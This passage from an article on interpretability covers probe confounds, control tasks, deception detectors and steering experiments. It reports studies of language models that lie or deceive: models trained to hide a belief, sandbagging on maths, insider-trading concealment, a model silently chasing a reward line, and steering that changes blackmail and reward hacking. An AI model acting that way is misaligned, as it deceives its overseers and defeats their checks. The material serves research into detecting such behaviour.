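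Testing the probe on held-out texts from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because pressure and deception go together there too. The researcher needs test texts in which that link is absent or reversed. If half the texts in each group mention pressure, the probe gets 250 right in each, or 50%. If 95% of the honest texts and 5% of the deceptive ones mention pressure, it scores 5%. A score far below chance is therefore often a sign of a confound, because the probe still separates the groups but the feature it detects is now common in the opposite group.

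Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strong such a link has to be before it makes probes worse. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes on the activations of two small models. They oversampled sentences that combined two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, to increase the correlation between the two in the training data. The probes got worse once the correlation passed about 0.5. In the pressure example the correlation is 0.9. Sentences from a grammar are much more uniform than real text, so 0.5 is not a safe limit for other data.

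### Random labels

An older worry was that a probe might learn the task on its own and reveal little about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A large enough probe could succeed by recognising each word and memorising its usual label.

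A control task tests how well a probe can memorise words. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
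| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network did almost as well on arbitrary labels. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. The forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more a probe can compute on its own, the less we can learn about the model from the probe's success.

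*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Researchers still use selectivity, though. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track when models learn 12 linguistic concepts during training.

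Testing a probe on random labels doesn't rule out confounds. A probe that detects only pressure would have high selectivity, because pressure predicts the real labels and has nothing to do with the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but the probe could just as well be detecting the confound.

A control task can detect a confound if the shuffled labels preserve it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which of a model's hidden states will succeed on a task. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on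 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the pressure example, the researcher would shuffle the labels separately among texts that mention pressure and texts that don't. A control probe could still score 95%, in which case the pressure detector's selectivity would be zero. This method works only for confounds the researcher has thought of.

### Contrast pairs

It is better to remove the confound when collecting the examples, by using contrast pairs, each made of two examples that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. The best-known deception probe, from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), used such pairs. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each factual statement appears twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once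 after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe trains on the response without its last five tokens, so the training text includes "The blue whale is the" but not the words that determine whether the sentence is true. Since the response is the same in both cases, its wording can't reveal the label.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on an evaluation (sandbagging). They also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector averages the scores over a whole response. With the threshold corrected, recall on a role-playing test fell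 from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

The pairs also have a weakness, because their instructions still differ. "Pretend you are a deceptive person" involves playing a character as well as deceiving, and Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. To measure the instructions' effect, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for only 2.7%. The result was almost the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

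On one test, in which a model under pressure lies about facts it knows, the standard instructions produced an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those instructions after seeing the results on that test, so developers who choose in advance should expect a lower score. When they chose one pair of instructions in advance, the average over ten tests rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test afterwards would have given 0.797. They recommend building a probe for the kind of deception that matters most.

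### Comparing the probe with the text alone

A classifier that uses only the text gives a rough measure of how well the wording predicts the label. For instance, McKenzie and colleagues' word-count classifier scored 88.9% on their high-stakes training data before they removed the examples whose wording most clearly revealed the label.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. It compares them with text classifiers that use word counts, short phrases, or sentence embeddings (lists of numbers from a separate model that summarise a sentence's meaning). On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94.0% of the time and the text classifiers 83% to 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. The probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8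 points to 22, which is good evidence that it uses more than surface cues. But its accuracy fell by about a third, so it probably relies on those cues to some extent.

Word lists need the same comparison. In an online discussion of Nanda's review, a commenter described an informal test of the J-lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that followed hints without saying so. The lens detected this behaviour with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so it is unclear whether the lens provided any information beyond what was in the transcript. When the commenter moved the labels to matching prompts without hints, the lens still scored 0.591. The commenter called this chance, but the interval around it, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5, so some of the 0.746 may come from differences between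 the prompts. The test was small and would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can't by itself show that the probe tracks the concept. The model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A probe that beats a word counter is using information the word counter can't extract, but that information could still be a subtler confound, such as topic or tone.

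### Removing the telltale words

Another check is to delete the words that best predict the label and see whether the probe still works. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when those words were deleted.

The probes clearly depended on those words, but if they had detected nothing else, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked nearly every harmless prompt above the malicious ones, so something in the remaining text was reversing the ranking. Deleting words can create new differences between the groups, and the result doesn't show that the activations contain no information about intent.

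Tracing which features a probe relies on can reveal the same problem without deleting anything. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that one feature behind a sentiment probe responded to superlatives and other words of praise, even when they were part of a name. Much of a toxicity probe's score came from two features in the first layer, where activations mostly represent the current word.

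A probe can also track the layout of the text instead of the concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes for a model's awareness of being tested mostly responded to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

### Lies and honest answers with identical wording

The strictest version of this check keeps the wording the same. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In this part, a model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Some of its denials are lies, because it has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer.

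For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

A persona direction is the difference between a model's mean activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. A direction based on characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was evidently detecting denial rather than lying.

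They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, within the range for random directions. The middle 95% of 1,000 random directions reached as high as 0.733. Random directions can do this well because the lies and the honest answers respond to different questions, so the two groups' activations differ on average and many directions pick up part of the difference. On the full set, where the wording differs too, the range for random directions reached 0.926. Comparing a direction's AUROC with 0.5 can therefore be very misleading.

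A denial is a lie when the model knows the answer, so the researchers built a direction for knowing the answer. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same scripted denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The table gives AUROCs for separating lies from honest denials with the same wording.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end of the random range |
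|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction scored clearly above the random range on Llama and Mistral, barely above it on Qwen, and not above it on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. The replies were the same, but the questions differed enough that a text classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly detect the kind of question. An ordinary deception probe scored 0.779 on Llama, too close to the knowledge direction's 0.793 to say which is better.

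### Testing on new kinds of deception

All the checks so far require the researcher to suspect a particular confound, or at least to know which words to suspect. Testing on a new domain can expose confounds nobody thought of, because such confounds are unlikely to accompany the concept in the same way in every domain.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on examples from each test scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even though they could use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong combination of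 directions.

Yoo and Skapars then tried to find better directions without using the new tests. They showed a language model the role-play examples at either extreme of each of the 100 directions, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Limiting the probe to the 19 top-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Directions with more abstract descriptions tended to transfer better than those tied to the details of the role-play.

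### What counts as a deceptive example

These tests all compare a probe's output with labels, and for deception the labels are uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Labelling a response deceptive therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and is trying to do.

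One difficulty is that behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply have learned a response to the name. A researcher could test for this by varying what Alice already believes and seeing whether the model adapts.

The model may also be playing a role. The insider-trading test casts it as a trading bot with an elaborate persona. In another test, it plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. An author who makes a character lie isn't deceiving the reader, and it is unclear whether the model is doing anything different.

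Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, a single message to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas from the Secret Service test and similar tests. Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case saying so was not a lie.

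Beliefs, desires and actions have to be inferred from one another. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably believes the bowl is empty. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Its only actions in a conversation are further statements, so there may be no behaviour that contradicts what it says.

Researchers could look for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, instead of deception. They would then not need to know the model's intentions. Smith and colleagues agree that lies are easier to produce and label, but point out that researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and that role-play causes the same problem as before.

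Another reply is to label examples by the model's written reasoning, since a model that writes that it intends to mislead the user leaves little doubt about the label. This introduces another confound, because every deceptive example then contains written intent, and a detector trained on such examples may miss deception that the model never writes down. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict their claims, though they expect real cases to be hard to label too.

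A detector trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic deception. One objection is that nobody can test this without some genuine examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a test before pausing a deployment because of a probe.

### Results on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made the most thorough attempt to meet these objections. They trained 13 model organisms, models deliberately given a known flaw, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, it identifies the user as female in its reasoning and uses feminine endings. When the user asks directly about their gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then does.

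The researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks where it was relevant but not strictly necessary. On these tasks, the gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, a model that underperforms at maths reasoned about doing so. This is stronger evidence of belief than there was for earlier model organisms, though it relies on the written reasoning being accurate.

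The detectors included the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new did-you-lie probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. A third detector ignored activations and used only how likely the model was to answer yes to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median scores for lies the models told because of a prompt and lies they told because of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

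| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored a trained lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75). But its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the threshold, set on ordinary instructions, no longer fell between the two groups.

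To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret in a prompt to a Qwen 3.5 27B that hadn't been trained to lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed there too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie lowered that probe's accuracy.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test's design partly explains that figure, because the researchers kept only examples where the belief was visible in the reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model is lying, so the tests leave out lies that nobody can yet detect.

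The results for prompted lies are more encouraging. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But prompted lies are easier to detect, and Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of the larger models to lie.

Al Zami and colleagues also scored their detectors on Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition that included both models trained to lie and models prompted to lie. On the eight datasets they could use, an ordinary deception probe averaged an AUROC of 0.784, which would have placed it fifth of 30. Their combination of persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th. The top entries used more active methods, such as having the suspect model judge its own transcript.

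Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. They think detectors could plausibly have a less ambitious use, as one of several tools for finding misbehaviour. For this use, it may not matter whether a probe responds to lying or to misconduct in general, as long as people examine the transcripts it flags.

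## Checking that the model uses the concept

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the model encodes a concept. The model may have retrieved the concept in case it helps answer a later question, as with Chicago at the token "Jordan", or produced it as a by-product of computing something else. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a concept can also stay readable after the model has finished using it. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to change its encoding and see what effect that has.

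### Removing everything a probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They removed, one at a time, six grammatical properties that probes could read from BERT's last layer.

To remove a property, the researchers trained a linear probe for it and deleted from every activation the directions that the probe used. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. For the starts of phrases, this took 18 rounds. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

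| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

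The probes detected phrase boundaries about as well as several other properties, but removing the boundary information did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss of word accuracy, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

The random control matters most for grammatical role. Removing information about grammatical role lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but this is weak evidence that BERT depends on it. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The evidence for part of speech is much better, because random deletions did far less damage than targeted ones.

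In this test BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 or 1.5 points, respectively, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which this test didn't examine. A finding that a model doesn't use a concept applies only to the layer and task tested.

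### Steering, ablation and swapping

Most researchers now change one or two directions instead of dozens. There are three common ways to do it. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

The number α sets the strength of the push. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts:

swap: h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V is a table whose two columns are the concept directions, c holds the amount of each direction in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1, 5). Then c is (3, 1), σ(c) is (1, 3), and the difference σ(c) − c is (−2, 2). Adding −2 of "spider" and 2 of "ant" to the activation gives (1, 3, 5). The third entry, which could hold anything else the model is representing, stays the same. Steering towards "ant" with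 α = 2 would give (3, 3, 5), which keeps all of the original "spider". Ablating "spider" would give (0, 1, 5).

The swap exchanges the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to reproducing the activation. In the formula, these amounts are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. For the activation (2, 0, 1) in the earlier J-space example, they are 2 for "grief" and 0 for "sadness". Exchanging them gives twice the "sadness" direction plus "letter", or (1.6, 1.2, 1). The multiply-and-add score a probe uses would be the wrong amount to exchange because real directions overlap. The same activation scored 1.6 for "sadness" although it contained only "grief" and "letter".

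### Swapping a hidden step

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to test whether Claude models depend on the hidden steps that the J-lens showed. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" at every token, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6. General damage to the model could have stopped it from answering 8, but would be unlikely to make it answer 6, the number of legs on an ant.

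The same method works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet ended its next line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme was already affecting the word before it.

The researchers then tried 50 questions with one hidden step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. A trial succeeded if the model's top choice became the answer that fit the alternative. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

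Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the hidden step (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer (the number), so the model was using the step before it had computed the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", it would have replaced the answer directly, and both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

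Researchers also tested whether different parts of the model can use the same direction. They replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

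*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a repeat of these experiments on three other models. On Qwen, the results were similar to Anthropic's, with 52% of hidden-step swaps and 42% of the 192 trials succeeding. On the other two models, hidden-step swaps succeeded only 29% and 6% of the time. The basic finding therefore isn't limited to Claude, but swaps work much less well on some models.

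All these swaps used J-lens directions, so they don't show whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built, without using the lens, a probe for each hidden step. To build the one for China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. They then split each probe into the part that 25 J-lens directions could reproduce, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder.

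On 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The remainder could have been working indirectly, with later layers using it to write the new concept into J-space, so the researchers repeated that swap while holding the J-space amounts at their original values. The success rate fell to 6%. A probe can evidently get most of its signal from a part of the activation that has little direct effect on the answer.

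### Readable in four tasks, used in two

The same concept can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For each task, they swapped the model's representation of the passage's language for that of another language across the tokens of the question.

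When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four tasks. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named the language as French and changed its answers to questions that depended on the language. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro.

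The swap had no effect on the other two tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, which it should have missed if it relied on the swapped concept. Results were much the same across eight passages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. An investigator who saw "Spanish" in the lens during the continuation task might therefore wrongly conclude that it caused the model to write in Spanish.

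The model must have some information about the language to continue the text. The researchers changed only the question's tokens, so the model could have got this information from the passage itself. It could also have used a representation that the J-lens doesn't read. So finding a concept in a reading does not prove that the model is using that copy of it.

In another experiment, by contrast, the model used a quantity that the lens did not show. The model had to continue a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, keeping the same layout, which requires tracking how many characters fit on a line. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

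When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line in the same passage, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The swap now changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model can therefore put the count into J-space when it has to report or reason about it, but does not need to do so to break a line.

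To see how much else bypasses J-space, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. When they ablated the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became clearly worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

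A blank J-lens reading can't rule out misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become automatic and run without using J-space.

### Editing a description

Researchers can also intervene by editing text. For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". This changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. The new rhyme was usually "mouse" or "house", but some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

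The edited description in this experiment contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. The researchers therefore tried an edit that didn't mention the expected output. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

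The researchers found a token at the end of the code where the NLA's description mentioned the reward, and changed "reward" to "penalty" in that description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and steered Opus with the difference between the two, at that token alone. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction, and it always gave a number. Making Opus more likely to say "penalty" would not explain this. The result is good evidence that Opus was using the information about the reward. It is weaker evidence that Opus now represented even numbers as penalised, because erasing the information about the reward would also have returned it to its usual odd answers.

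### Emotion concepts

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest set of steering experiments on a single family of concepts, 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, about a character who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce confounds.

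To test whether these directions affected the model's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They also measured how active each emotion's direction was when the model read about each activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

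The researchers then steered the model on the words describing half the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some rival would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's original relationship with preference and its steering effect was 0.85, so directions that predicted the model's preferences well also tended to be good at changing them.

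These pushes were large, at half the typical length of an activation. A "hostile" signal on a task's description may make the model take the task for a different, nastier one, and the change in score alone can't distinguish this from a change in how the model evaluates the same task. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

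### How interventions mislead

Steering shows that adding a concept is enough to change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally depends on it. Adding "blissful" increases Sonnet's preference for an activity, but Sonnet's choices might ordinarily depend on something else. To show that the concept is necessary, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Gurnee and colleagues ran this check on Haiku 4.5 after training it to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The training made the model more honest even when nobody interrupted. In a test where it had to summarise work containing a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had also become more active in the lens. Ablating 176 such words brought the score back up to 0.22.

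Removing 176 directions could have made any model worse, so they also removed them from the model as it was before the training. Its score stayed at 0.25, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. A second test, in which the model played professionals with hidden instructions to deceive, was less clear. Removing the directions raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect evidently had nothing to do with the new training.

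Ablating a concept can also have no effect even though the model uses it. In BERT, probes could find the starts of phrases until 18 rounds of deletion had been done, so removing only the first probe's directions would have left plenty for the model to use. Later layers can also rebuild a concept removed at an earlier layer, which is why Gurnee and colleagues held some amounts fixed in every layer. If removing one direction at one layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

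A strong enough push can create an activation that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at increasing strengths and had a language model grade the fluency of the text they produced. While the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to words that were already among the model's most likely 2.5%. In some models, stronger pushes made unlikely words more probable, but by then the text had deteriorated. Researchers should therefore report how strong a push they needed and whether the model could still write normally.

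### Why a good detector can be a poor control

A direction that detects a concept well often steers badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the best directions for detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The two differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering directions were consistently closer to the difference in means.

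*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separated made-up entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1 from the fifth layer onwards. Steering along it to stop the model from inventing facts about things that don't exist made the inventions worse. The paper traces this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the entity is unfamiliar. A second direction, about 80 degrees from the first, did make the model decline to answer, but it was a weak detector. Turning the first direction 15 degrees towards the second raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%.

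Shafran and Geva offer a more general explanation. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. For a small push, the change in that probability is approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of the words the model might say next. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is p, responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1%. The same push has about five times as much effect at 50% as at 1%. Alignment is the correlation between each word's change in score and whether the word belongs to the concept. If alignment is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

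They tested this with 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text, comparing the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter on each factor. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could suppress it. The formula already implies that each factor matters for tiny pushes, so the useful finding is that this also holds for pushes of a practical size.

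Alignment can vary widely within one prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards green has an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the last token. Pushing at the earlier position is about three times as effective at making the model answer "green", even though that position has less than a third of the capacity. A researcher who steered only at the last token could easily conclude that the model barely uses the direction.

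Responsiveness may explain another finding in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Steering towards "unknown" on factual questions made models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they were wrong and uncertain, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they were wrong and confident. A confident model presumably gives very little probability to words that admit ignorance, so the same steering has less effect.

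The capacity measurements also show a problem with using random directions as a control. At any given moment, the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Most random pushes therefore have little effect on the output, and a concept direction could have a larger effect just by overlapping more with those few dozen. Shafran and Geva found that difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones. Comparing against a push of equal size along the direction for an unrelated concept would be a stricter test.

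The same idea can produce probes that steer better, by limiting each probe to the 128 directions with the most capacity. The typical improvement in steering ranged from 17% on Llama to 118% on Gemma, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. These "causal probes" often did no better than difference in means, which is simpler, so a developer who needs to steer could try that first.

### Early in training, and in separate circuits

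Models may encode a concept long before they use it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this on Pythia, a series of open models with published copies from throughout training. The study used four types of simple task and covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. After only 1,000 training steps, probes could read the correct answer in every size of model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But pushing activations along the probes' directions had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage.

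Four of the other five results were in the first 2,000 steps, where the push made the right answer less likely. The only positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 tests should pass the study's threshold by chance, so this positive effect probably means little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four negative results because they occurred so close together.

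At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing, so a nearly perfect probe at that stage may be reading something simple in the prompt. If so, it is unsurprising that pushing along the probe's direction has no effect. The later results are more interesting because by the end of training the same model's answer scores had an AUROC of 0.909, and steering still had no detectable effect. But the test could miss small effects in the larger models, and it used only small pushes at a single place on narrow tasks. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results. The study is a good reason not to assume that a direction a probe can read will also steer the model, but it doesn't show that the encoded answer goes unused in these models.

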